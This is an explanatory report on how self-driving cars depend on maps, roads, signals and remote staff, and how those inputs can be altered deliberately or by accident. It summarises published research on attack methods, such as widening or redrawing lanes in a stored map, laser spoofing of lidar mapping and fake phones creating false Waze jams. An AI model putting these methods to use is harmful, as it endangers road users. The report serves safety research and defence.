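# Attacks on self-driving cars, and accidental disruption of them, through maps, roads and signals

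## What a self-driving car takes from its surroundings

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for part or all of a journey. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades such systems from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (able to handle every driving situation). At level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. Driverless taxis are level 4. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, explains that a level 4 car needs no driver but works only within its operational design domain: the places, roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Waymo (2026), an American operator of driverless taxis, reports that it has driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, in more than ten cities.

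A self-driving car relies on many things its maker neither owns nor guards, including road markings, traffic lights, satellite signals, a map that surveyors made months earlier and occasional advice from remote staff. The car and the roads, signs, maps, signals and people its driving depends on form a vehicle-plus-surroundings system. Someone who alters a part of that system outside the car can change how the car drives without touching it. Road works, worn paint, a flood or a power cut can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

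### One junction, stage by stage

A driverless taxi turning left at a junction with traffic lights might have to deal with a cyclist waiting on the far side, a pedestrian at the crossing, and a road crew that has coned off part of the street it will enter. Its software does this in stages: sensing, perception, localization, prediction, planning and control.

A self-driving car collects raw readings from several kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour, so they are the sensor used for traffic lights and signs. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return from objects to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works well in rain, fog and snow. Waymo lists 29 cameras on its Jaguar taxis. In February 2026 it announced the move of its sixth-generation system to fully driverless operation. That system has fewer than half as many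 cameras, with 17 megapixels each, plus microphones that pick up sirens and railway crossings. Each kind of sensor has its own weaknesses. Raindrops, grime and ice obscure a camera's view, and highly reflective signs can distort a lidar's point cloud. Waymo says it has added cleaning systems, redesigned its lidar, and relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited, but its announcement gives no failure rates. Sensor fusion combines the readings of several kinds of sensor into one estimate.

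Perception identifies the things in the sensor readings that matter for driving, such as a red light, a cyclist or a row of cones. At this stage, many systems also use the readings to build a live map of lanes and road edges as the car drives. Lyu, Berrio Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Online High-Definition Map Construction for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the usual form, a view from above that shows lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings around the car. If a road crew repaints the lanes overnight, a live map can include the new lines the next morning. But it covers only what the sensors can detect, and a lorry in the next lane can hide half the junction.

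Localization is the task of working out the car's exact position, and lanes leave little room for error. *WIP* (Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), a study of tampering with stored maps, simulated a car 1.895 metres wide in a Tokyo lane of about 3 metres, which leaves some 55 centimetres on either side. *High-Definition Maps* (Elghazaly, Frank and colleagues, 2023) puts the precision a car needs at 10 centimetres. A satellite receiver, which computes its position from the timing of signals from several satellites, does not reliably achieve that in a city. Waymo says that GPS, the American satellite system, "can lose signal strength". The software therefore compares lidar and camera data with a stored map of the same street, and motion sensors track the car's movement between comparisons. *Cyber-Attacks against AI Stack in Autonomous Driving & Intelligent Transportation*, by Qi Alfred Chen,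 a security researcher at the University of California, Irvine, gives 5.4 centimetres as the accuracy that GPS, lidar and motion sensors can reach together. Any error in the computed position carries over to the later stages.

Prediction uses the observed movement of the cyclist and the oncoming cars to estimate where they will be over the next few seconds. It also uses the stored map, since most drivers follow the lanes. Planning then chooses the taxi's course. Sato and colleagues divide planning into three levels: the route through the road network, the decisions governed by traffic rules (wait, turn, change lane), and the exact path and speed. Planning gets the lane connections and the speed limit from the map, and the red light and the cones from perception.

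While the taxi waits, it may also receive V2X messages and remote assistance. V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, is a family of radio messages between vehicles and other vehicles, traffic lights or roadside equipment. A car sends and receives them through an on-board unit, and a junction does so through a roadside unit. Typical uses are collision warnings and traffic lights that adapt to approaching vehicles. Waymo's cars read the colour of a traffic light with their cameras, so a driverless car does not need V2X for this. If the cones leave no path that the software accepts, remote assistance staff can answer a query from the car or suggest a way round, while the on-board software keeps driving.

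Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. Elghazaly and colleagues note that it does not use the map directly. A false lane in the map therefore affects how the car moves only if planning has already based a path on it.

In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry overwhelmingly kept the stages in separate modules and used single end-to-end networks only for demonstrations. This has since shifted. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model whose last part forecasts the behaviour of other road users, produces high-definition maps and generates the car's path. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows that the model takes input from cameras, lidar and radar. The tasks and sensors are the same as before, but the tasks are now harder to separate, which makes it harder to find where an error began.

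### What a stored map holds

The stored map in this report is a high-definition (HD) map, which shows individual lanes, is accurate to centimetres, and is prepared before the car drives the road. Elghazaly and colleagues trace the idea to a workshop at Mercedes-Benz in Stuttgart in 2010. Ordinary digital maps are accurate to between 5 and 10 metres, which is enough to tell a driver which street to take but not to keep a car in its lane. Engineers sometimes call the HD map a virtual sensor because it covers the road beyond the next bend, which physical sensors can't reach.

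No standard specifies what such a map must contain. The suppliers HERE and TomTom use three layers, and a BMW project used two. Elghazaly and colleagues combine the various schemes into six layers. Sato and colleagues give an update interval for each layer, with figures from the Automotive Edge Computing Consortium, an industry body.

| Layer | What it holds | Update interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base map | Three-dimensional model of the street, usually a lidar point cloud; the main reference for localization | Weeks to months |
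| Geometric map | Position and shape of lanes, kerbs, crossings and signs | Days to weeks |
| Semantic map | Meaning of those shapes: speed limits, lane directions, which point is a traffic light | Days to weeks |
| Road connectivity | Which lane leads into which, and the permitted turns | Days to weeks |
| Priors | Patterns from past drives, such as traffic flow or when parking bays fill up | Every few hours |
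| Real-time data | Congestion, closures, weather, road works | Continuous |

These intervals describe map layers in general, not what any one company achieves. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) attributes the expense of meeting them to special survey vehicles, whose cost limits how much area a mapmaker can cover and how often it can return. But streets change less than engineers once feared. Nuro, a developer of driverless vehicles, reports in *Exploring HD Mapping That Scales* that away from construction sites many mapped features stayed the same for months or years, so companies could detect the few changes on the road and have human labellers correct the map. The map is therefore most likely to be wrong around road works, where the street is also hardest to interpret.

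Map makers are also moving to lighter maps. *Maps for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one kind that keeps the essential lane data and uses ordinary cars for updates, and a newer kind that stores knowledge of roads in a neural network. The newer kind may have no explicit lanes that an inspector could compare with the street.

### The inputs, and who can change them

A system's attack surface is all the points at which someone can feed it false input or interfere with it. For a self-driving car, much of this surface lies outside the vehicle. A physical-world attack alters objects, surfaces or light near the car and needs no access to its software. Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver or sensor accepts as real, and jamming means drowning out a signal so that the car cannot use it.

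Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, collect many examples of altered signs, road surfaces and lighting. They also list sudden events that can happen without an attacker, such as unplanned construction zones, breakdowns and unexpected weather. Live maps are a more recent target. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found no earlier physical attack on them and presents one that uses slight interference at the roadside. The table below compares deliberate and accidental changes. "Control" in the second column means practical control, because standards and law separately determine who must maintain each input.

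| Outside input | Who controls it | Deliberate alteration | Accidental change | Reach of one alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings, road edges and roadside objects (the raw material of the live map) | Road authority, but open to any passer-by | False or projected lines, patches, objects at the roadside | Wear, leftover lines after road works, snow, floods | Cars that pass the spot |
| Traffic signs | Road authority, but open to any passer-by | Stickers, reflected light, a false sign on a screen | Dirt, glare, damage, overgrown branches | Cars that pass the spot |
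| Traffic lights | Road authority | Light aimed at the camera, interference with the signal's controller | Failed lamp, low sun, power cut | Cars that pass; in a power cut, a whole district |
| Light, laser and radar echoes at the sensors | Nobody | Spoofing, jamming | Rain, spray, grime, reflective surfaces | Mostly one car |
| Satellite positioning | Governments that run the satellites; nobody at street level | Spoofing, jamming | Tall buildings, tunnels | Every receiver in range |
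| HD map | Map supplier or fleet operator | False entry at a supplier, on a server or in an update | Street changes before the map does | Every car that uses the map |
| V2X messages | Owners of other vehicles and of roadside units | False messages from a genuine unit, jamming | Faulty unit, lost radio link | Every receiver in range |
| Remote assistance | Fleet operator | Impersonation of staff, jamming of the mobile link | Mistaken advice, network failure, too many requests at once | One car for a piece of advice; the fleet for an outage |

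The inputs differ most in how many cars a single attack or accident can affect. A sticker on a stop sign can affect only the cars that drive past it. Many cars fetch their map from one central server, and Sato and colleagues argue that someone who alters the map there affects all of them together. Accidents can be just as widespread, such as a power cut that turns off every traffic signal in a district within a second.

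A local alteration can also spread. Fleets help keep HD maps current with readings from their own cars. Sato and colleagues suggest that false markings on a single street might therefore enter the shared map, but they did not test this. Operators do check their maps. Waymo (2020) said that it tests and verifies each map before sending it to the rest of the fleet, and Nuro describes a process that includes human labellers. But these checks seem better suited to catching processing errors than a false line that really was on the road when the survey car passed.

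### From a wrong reading to a wrong move

A misread sign is a component-level effect, an error in one part of the software. It does not guarantee a system-level effect, a change in what the whole vehicle does, such as failing to stop. Shen and colleagues give two reasons for this. The object that perception missed may still be too far away to matter for braking, or object tracking, which follows things from one camera frame to the next, may make up for a brief lapse. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, adds that a false reading has to survive sensor fusion before it can have any effect.

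The later stages can also make an error worse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a phantom vehicle at middle distance is too far away to trigger hard braking by itself. But if it appears to move, the prediction stage may extend its path into the taxi's, and the planning stage then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

Much of the early evidence comes from the first stages of the driving software. In 2022, Shen and colleagues surveyed 53 papers, of which more than 86 per cent targeted perception and none studied prediction or planning. A high rate of misread signs in such studies measures errors at the stage furthest from steering and braking. Shen and colleagues also count more than crashes as system-level harm. They include broken traffic rules, and cars that stand still because the software reports an obstacle or a red light that does not exist. A stranded car can block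 everyone behind it.

### Altered surroundings and break-ins

An attacker who breaks into the car's computers or internal network can crash the software or interrupt the messages between its parts. General computer security measures, such as passwords, encryption and prompt repair of faulty code, defend against break-ins but not against a false line painted on the road. The camera takes an accurate picture of the false line, and the software processes it like any other picture. The car's records may therefore contain nothing to distinguish an attack from a badly painted street.

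Maps, V2X and remote assistance lie somewhere in between. An attacker may well have to break into a system to alter an HD map, but that system could be a supplier's server rather than the car. Sato and colleagues assumed no access to the car's internal computers when they widened a lane in a stored map to test the effect on a simulated car's path. A digital signature on a map update lets the car check who issued the file and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether the lane is where the map puts it. If a false entry began with a trusted supplier, the signature will still be valid. V2X has the same gap because a vehicle's owner can make its genuine radio unit broadcast false data, as Chen points out.

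The car's remaining option is to compare one source with another, such as the stored map with the live map, or a radio message about a traffic light with the camera's image of that light. This helps only if one person cannot easily alter both sources together, and if the designers have decided which source the car should follow when the two differ.

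## How much should a car depend on maps and roadside systems?

Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about whether to give a car a stored map to check its live map against. Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu survey streets before their taxis carry passengers there. Tesla and the British company Wayve want cars that can drive on streets nobody has surveyed for them. Security researchers have found ways to mislead the software of both kinds of car.

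### Preparing the surroundings for the car

Waymo calls its HD map a "prior", a statistical term for what one believes before seeing the evidence. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as "another input" that the software uses alongside the sensors. The company says the map helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and frees the on-board computer to work on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map also gives Waymo a head start on the testing it must do before carrying passengers in a new city.

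In 2020, Waymo gave an example of how this works at a junction where another car approaches from a side street. The taxi's sensors can measure the other car's speed, but the stop sign on that street faces the other driver. The stored map includes the sign, so the software can work out that the car should stop but is going too fast to do so, and the taxi can react early. Waymo's map also holds information that is not visible, such as San Francisco's Safety Zones. These are bus and streetcar stops where the law forbids drivers to pass a stopped bus at more than 10 miles per hour unless otherwise posted.

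Stored maps go out of date, and Waymo relies on its own fleet to correct them. When the software finds a difference between the sensor data and the map, the car can take another route and immediately send the change to the operations centre and the other cars. By 2020 Waymo had automated most of this work, and its mapping team checked the uploads only "in some cases". Sharing changes this quickly leaves less time to catch an error before it reaches the fleet.

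Waymo also restricts where and when its cars drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) allows driving on every type of road, at every speed limit, at all hours, and in rain and fog, but only inside a marked part of California and not when snow or ice is widespread on the roads. The company can tighten these limits at any time, for example in certain weather or around certain road features. If a car meets conditions outside the limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. Waymo carries out further validation before it goes driverless in any new area. According to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026), the company starts there by mapping the city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel.

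An operator can shrink such limits quickly. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, after California banned its driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered work zones. But those freeways had been inside the declared limits until then, so the limits had not kept the cars out of the work zones.

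Self-driving cars also depend on remote staff. Waymo has about 70 on duty at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), and about 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so each person covers about 43 cars. That can work only if the cars rarely need help. Seven companies answered questions about remote staff from US senator Edward Markey, but none said how often their staff step in.

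Signal delay limits what remote staff can do. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay between a car and its staff at 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 2 metres in the shorter time and 3.5 metres in the longer, and the reply takes as long again. This makes it risky to steer a moving car from an office. Waymo says its staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026), except that a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents can move a car that has already stopped.

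Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, describes a similar arrangement in letters that Senator Markey's office published. The specialists make suggestions, and the truck's software acts on one only if it finds a safe way to do so. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this and points to a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car.

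Baidu's taxis may depend more on staff. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go service and another Chinese operator, WeRide, use teleoperation, in which a person drives the car remotely.

China also installs equipment along its roads. In its vehicle-road-cloud programme, roadside cameras and radar monitor traffic, a cloud platform combines their readings, and connected cars receive the result by radio. The government chose 20 pilot cities for the programme in 2024. The best argument for this approach is that a roadside camera can detect a pedestrian whom a parked lorry hides from the car's own sensors. Baidu took the idea furthest in 2021 with Apollo Air, a project with Tsinghua University that aimed for level 4 driving using only data from roadside sensors.

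### Enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "enveloping" for adapting an environment to suit a machine. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach, and a factory robot works well partly because engineers have arranged everything inside its envelope to suit it. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argues that people have been doing the same to the world at large for decades without fully realising it. A dishwasher is a household example. It washes dishes in a closed box that contains only dishes, water and soap, so nobody had to build a robot that could stand at a sink and tell a plate from other objects.

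Floridi applies this to driverless vehicles. In his view, they were getting around more easily because "the 'around' they need to negotiate" had come to suit machines of limited ability, not because anyone had built real intelligence. A surveyed city with a set boundary fits his description well. Floridi describes this trend without recommending it, and warns that people may end up adjusting to their machines because "that is the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work".

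Floridi uses the envelope to explain when a machine will succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that it also determines when a machine is morally acceptable. Nobody can fully explain why a learned model produced a particular output, but Robbins thinks this matters less than people suppose, provided they know five things about the machine: its training data, possible inputs, possible outputs, function, and operating boundaries. A Go-playing program easily meets this standard, because the worst it can do in any position is make a bad legal move.

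Cars are the hard case because they face endless possible inputs and can kill people. Robbins describes what a full envelope for a car would require. Signs and lane lines would send signals that cars could read through mud and fog. The road would have no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and the cars would be unable to leave the prepared zone. He concludes that if such an envelope is too difficult to create, using the machine is unethical, and he gives driverless cars as his example.

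The argument for prepared surroundings therefore also becomes an objection to Waymo. The company declares where its cars can operate, which is one of the things Robbins asks for, but cyclists can still behave unpredictably within those boundaries. Waymo would point to its results, having claimed in 2025 that its cars had more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. That is the company's own figure, though even a much smaller improvement would be hard to dismiss. Robbins holds that no such figure removes what is disturbing about a car that may hit someone for reasons nobody knows. For ordinary traffic, the results seem the better guide, since his standard would keep a car off the road even if it injured far fewer people than the drivers it replaced. It is less clear that they settle the matter when somebody is trying to make the car fail.

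### Relying on the car's own sensors

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued against HD maps at an investor event in 2019. He reasoned that a car that needs the map will fail when the street changes, while a car that can cope with the change did not need the map, so the company wasted its money on the survey. Waymo's reply is, in effect, that a car might manage without the map and still drive better with it, just as a person drives better in fog on a familiar road.

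Wayve's case rests more on scale. Its web page *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* calls the company's software "mapless" and says that it needs no HD maps and so spreads easily to new roads and cities. City AM's *Wayve* quotes Katie Fisher, a vice president of the company, as saying that without such maps "we don't operate within a geofence", a boundary outside which the car will not drive. Carmakers could then install the software at the factory and sell the car anywhere. Fisher also called hand-coded driving rules "brittle", because they break in situations that their programmers did not foresee.

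By Fisher's figures, London has 20 times as much changing construction as San Francisco and 10 times as many pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Where roadworks move that often, a map made last month will often be wrong, so a company that depends on maps has to keep surveying. According to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve's software drove in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan within a year, without being tuned for each city beforehand. This is evidence that the software can run without a local survey, but the number of cities doesn't show how often a person would have had to take over.

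The same reasoning applies to links to outside systems. A car that does everything on board has fewer ways to get stuck waiting for an answer. A mobile network can fail, and a traffic light can lose power. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many Waymo taxis stood still while requests to remote staff piled up.

Wayve's progress also poses a problem for Floridi's account. If software can drive in a city that nobody has prepared for it, the software itself has improved, not only its surroundings. But a street is already a kind of envelope, with painted lanes, standard signs and kerbs that separate people from cars. Wayve does without the extra layer that Waymo adds, but it still uses the lanes and signs that road authorities have provided for a century.

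### What map data Tesla and Wayve still use

A "mapless" car drives without an HD map, but a taxi still needs some kind of map to plan a route to an address. In 2019, Wayve described its early test cars as driving with cameras and a basic satnav. EMMA, a research model that Waymo built to test a simpler design, uses only cameras and no HD map, but it still receives ordinary route guidance like that from Google Maps (AI Engineer, 2025).

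Tesla's cars store a good deal of map data. According to Not a Tesla App, a site for Tesla owners, a car downloads map files of several gigabytes over Wi-Fi, region by region. The data comes from Google and Tesla. Musk had earlier confirmed that Tesla would make its own maps from the fleet's driving data, and *Tesla will build its own maps using driving data from the fleet* links this to car parks and private land. Teslarati, a Tesla news site, lists more sources: Google Maps, TomTom, the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap, a routing program called Valhalla, and fleet data. Its writer complains that these can conflict over lane shapes or a road's status, and that wrong navigation is his most common reason for interrupting Tesla's Full Self-Driving software.

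A false entry in a navigation map can send any car that follows a route down the wrong street or into a closed one. It should not be able to shift the car half a metre sideways within its lane, because the car's position in the lane comes from its sensors. A car that uses an HD map for localization is open to both errors.

Tesla also uses remote staff. It told Markey that they occasionally drive its taxis at up to 10 miles per hour, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance Markey investigation Waymo Tesla* (2026). Waymo's staff can at most prompt a car to move at 2 miles per hour. Tesla therefore gives its remote staff more direct control than Waymo does, even though its cars are designed to be more self-reliant.

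### How far the designs differ in late 2026

Several years ago, Waymo's software had separate modules and hand-written rules, while Wayve's was a single network that turned camera images into steering. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that this difference has mostly disappeared, because Waymo now trains its model end to end as well. End-to-end training uses errors in the final path to correct every earlier part of the network, so the parts learn together.

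Two differences remain in the software. While planning a path, Waymo's model still produces an explicit list of objects and road elements, which engineers and other programs can inspect. A separate on-board program then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's on-board software, defended this approach by saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car on the road cannot simply try again. He also said that better AI cannot make up for missing sensors or a missing HD map. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest record.

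Stored maps are still useful. A company can choose a single learned model and still use an HD map, as Waymo does. Waymo's model can also generate such maps, so the distinction between stored and live maps is less sharp than it was. A program that checks paths against traffic law also needs the speed limit and lane direction, and a stored map is an obvious source.

We can't yet tell from the driving record which side is right about maps. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million driverless miles, all with HD maps, but they also had lidar, radar, remote staff and over 15 years of development behind them, and nobody can separate how much the maps contributed from the rest. Tesla uses cameras alone, and when it answered Markey in early 2026, most of its taxis still had a safety driver in the front passenger seat. London may offer a fairer comparison. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Driverless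 robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) described a Wayve car on the road there ahead of rides through Uber's app, while Waymo was testing without passengers and Baidu was running similar early tests with the taxi firm Freenow.

### Any input that a stranger can alter

Security researchers start by asking, for each input, who could change it and what the car would then do. They count an input as part of the attack surface if a stranger can alter it, whether the designers meant it as a convenience or a safeguard.

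Designers can choose which weaknesses a car has, but every option has some. A car with a stored map is vulnerable to the kind of false lane that Sato and colleagues tested. A car without one still depends on a map it builds as it drives, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* describes a roadside attack on that kind of map. Connected roads add the risk of false radio messages.

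Floridi comes close to the same conclusion in *Enveloping the World*, observing that some of the pressing problems of cyber-security arise in highly enveloped settings, where the relevant data are all machine-readable and programs act on them in fractions of a second, before a person has time to look at them. Robbins's transmitting stop sign illustrates this. It would solve the problem of mud and fog, as he intended, but it would also let someone with a radio attempt the kind of tampering that now takes a ladder and a sticker, and every receiver in range would pick up the attacker's signal.

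The question also applies to remote staff. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) summarises a letter in which Markey warned the companies that overseas centres "may be more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors". His warning is not a research finding. An intruder could do much more from a desk that controls the car directly than from one that only gives advice, where they would still have to get past the software's own checks.

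Removing an outside input makes a car depend more on the ones that remain, so having fewer inputs does not necessarily make it safer. A car with only cameras has no other source to check a false image against. Lidar and a stored map are two more sources that an attacker could try to corrupt, but the car can also compare the camera images with each of them to detect that something is wrong.

The researchers' best reply to Waymo's mileage is that 200 million miles on ordinary streets test the cars against road works and bad weather at the rate these naturally occur, but attacks have no natural rate. An attacker looks for the one arrangement of paint or light that the software handles badly and puts it where it will do the most harm. Cars that are easy to attack could still have a long record without such an event if nobody has tried.

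Few people steal stop signs, though doing so endangers human drivers, and vandals may leave driverless cars alone too. But tampering that misleads software differs in two important ways. First, some changes would seem harmless to a person or go unnoticed, so nobody would report them. Second, the cars in a fleet run the same software, so an arrangement that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

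### The questions on which they part

The dispute turns on six questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Does a stored map add a weakness or a check? Waymo's design pays off if the map corrects the sensors more often than it misleads them. Tesla and Wayve expect the map to be wrong in the places where the street has changed and the car most needs help.

2. Can altered roads and signs move a whole vehicle? Cars with fewer inputs have fewer chances to correct a misread sign before it affects braking or steering, so a result for one make of car may not hold for another.

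3. Can a car trust signals from outside? A roadside camera is most useful when it detects something that the car cannot. For the same reason, the car has no way to check it. If a message reports a pedestrian behind a lorry, the software must either believe the message or ignore it.

4. Is stopping safe? Waymo's limits assume that a car in trouble can reach a safe state, which usually means standing still. That is reasonable for one taxi on a quiet street and much less so for dozens at busy junctions, or for a car in a live freeway lane. If a false signal is enough to stop a car, an attacker may not need to steer it at all.

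5. Does malice or ordinary change matter more? The answer affects where the money should go. Faster map updates help when a lane moved last night, but they would also deliver a false entry to the fleet sooner.

6. Who must keep the surroundings in order? If a car needs clear paint and working lights, a road authority's neglect becomes a fault in a product that the authority did not design. Wayve's approach would leave road authorities with roughly the duties they already have towards human drivers. China's programme gives public bodies new equipment to maintain and secure. And if cities have to rebuild their streets so that the cars can cope, everyone who walks or cycles there will have to live with the changes, which is the cost that Floridi warned about.

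## Stored maps: a way in for attackers or a check on the sensors?

Researchers have tested stored maps both as a way to attack self-driving cars and as a way to detect attacks. At Waseda University in Tokyo, Miyu Sato and colleagues put false lanes into a stored map to see how far a simulated car would follow them. At the University of California, Irvine, Takami Sato, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, used a public map to identify when camera software had detected a false lane. Whether a stored map makes a given car more or less vulnerable depends on how easily someone can put false data into the map and on what the car does when the map and the sensors differ.

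Some driving software does not compare the stored map's lane lines with the road. Takami Sato and colleagues write that two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, take lane lines from the map without detecting them on the road. A car that works this way would have no onboard check against a false lane in the map.

### How false data can get into a map

Miyu Sato and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the map's format and the roads the target is likely to use. The attacker could tamper with the map through its suppliers or its update process, or edit it directly if it is public. They could also alter the road and wait for a mapping car to record the change.

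The supply chain is likely to grow longer. Miyu Sato and colleagues expect government agencies and private companies to share the work of managing HD maps, and cloud servers to distribute them. An insider or intruder at one of these organisations could add a false entry that cars would receive as a normal update. The entry would last longest in the base map, which suppliers update least often. In the real-time layer it would reach cars at once, but newer data would replace it sooner.

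The update process is vulnerable to false reports because it merges observations from many cars. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* describes an attack in which a group of vehicles send the same false data about one area until the mapping service changes the map. The service then passes the change to cars that were never near that area.

Uncompromised mapping cars could also report fake lane markings, and attackers may be able to mislead them with lasers too. Fukunaga and Sugawara studied SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), in which a vehicle builds a map while working out its own position in it. They measured how an attacker's laser could affect a lidar indoors and outdoors, then fed similar false returns to a SLAM program in simulation. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a later study of laser attacks, Fukunaga and Sugawara showed that even random false returns can corrupt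 the point-cloud map.

Attackers can alter some public maps simply by editing them. Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, and Miyu Sato and colleagues point out that some HD maps draw on it. The navigation app Waze also relies on volunteers, who can draw new roads and change turn restrictions. Arvinte's *Cum și de ce te păcălește Waze uneori* (2026), a Romanian article on Waze's errors, cites users on the company's own forums who say the maps have few protections against editing mistakes and vandalism. Waze restricts changes to critical infrastructure, and other volunteers usually correct bad edits, but a car may use the map before anyone notices the error.

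Miyu Sato and colleagues identified these routes by analysis but did not test them. In their experiment, they edited the map file directly, so their results show the effect of a false lane once it is in the map, but not how hard it would be to insert one.

### A lane widened in the map

The Waseda team ran Autoware in AWSIM, a 3D simulator of city streets, with an open map of the Nishi-Shinjuku district of Tokyo. They picked a 57-metre lane section at a junction, about 3 metres wide, and widened it in the map to 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0 metres in turn. Each time, they told the simulated car to drive across the junction and compared its path with the one it took using the correct map.

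They measured the difference by the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, joined by a lead. Each may slow down or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. For paths P and Q it is

d(P, Q) = inf over α, β of max over t in [0, 1] of ‖P(α(t)) − Q(β(t))‖,

where α and β describe how the two walkers move along their paths. The measure therefore reflects the worst gap between the paths, not the average one.

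| Lane width in the map | Change in planned path | Change in driven path (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped early |

The team treated any deviation above 0.5 metres as unsafe because the car has little more than that to spare on each side. Even the smallest widening of the lane took the car past that limit when deviation was measured by the Fréchet distance. The team also measured the planned path's deviation at five fixed points along the lane, and this exceeded the limit only when the lane was wider than 4.0 metres.

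Each extra half metre of lane width moved the planned path by about a quarter of a metre, as expected if the software aims for the middle of the lane and only one edge has moved. The driven path was 6 to 8 centimetres further out than the planned one, so the control stage did not correct the error.

At 5.0 metres the car stopped before reaching its destination. Miyu Sato and colleagues attribute this to an unrealistic planned path caused by the sudden change in width. An attacker who wanted to steer the car to a particular place would have to widen the lane gradually, but stopping the car this way would be enough to block the junction.

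The team then extended the lane into the opposing one and added a centreline, a stored line down the middle of a lane for the car to follow, and the car kept strictly to it. This seems more serious than the widening, because an attacker who can add a centreline can choose the car's path and avoid the early stop. The team showed the path but did not give a distance for it.

These tests used a simulator and one map format, and covered only junctions. Miyu Sato and colleagues acknowledge that a real car's cameras, lidar and radar might compensate for some map errors. They also say that snow, dust or faded paint would make a car rely more on the map, so a false entry could do more harm in those conditions than in their tests. They expect similar weaknesses in other systems that plan from stored lanes, such as Apollo, but urge caution in applying the findings to cars like Tesla's, which depend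 mainly on live perception. The study is also a poor guide to how a Waymo taxi would behave, since Waymo uses its map alongside its sensors.

### Traffic data from strangers' phones

Traffic data is easier to falsify than lane data, because navigation services collect it from strangers' phones. Waze, which had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013, estimates traffic speed from its users' phone positions and lets them report accidents and closures. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) wrote software that posed as phones in moving cars, and called these fake phones "ghost riders".

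On an empty road, one slow ghost rider was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. The result was the same on 18 roads in five American states and British Columbia. On busier roads, the ghost riders had to outvote real drivers. Wang and colleagues found that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group, and inferred this formula:

estimated speed = (speed of larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of smaller group) ÷ number of cars.

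Suppose three phones report 30 miles per hour and two report 65. The plain average is 44, but the formula gives 35.6. Waze marked a highway as congested below 40, so the three slow phones would make it show a jam, which a plain average would not. A formula like this makes sense when errors are rare and random, since it reduces the influence of one odd phone, but it works against the service when one person controls most of the phones.

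In a 50-minute test, three slow ghost riders (simulated Waze users) kept a false jam on the map even though two fast ones, standing in for honest drivers, passed every ten minutes. In another test, 1,000 ghost riders running on a single server kept up a false jam on a rural Texas highway for an hour. The team worked at night on roads with no other Waze users nearby, to avoid diverting anyone. False reports of accidents and road works also appeared on Google Maps within about two minutes, without any check, but false jams did not.

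The researchers informed Google, and an update in April 2016 greatly reduced the location data that the app sends. They still considered fake phones an unsolved problem. They proposed making phones prove, over short-range Wi-Fi, that they have been near each other. A fake phone can never be near a real driver's phone, so fake phones form a cluster with few links to the rest. In a simulation with 10,000 honest users, an attacker needed at least 500 real phones, carried around among real drivers, to hide 1,000 fake ones.

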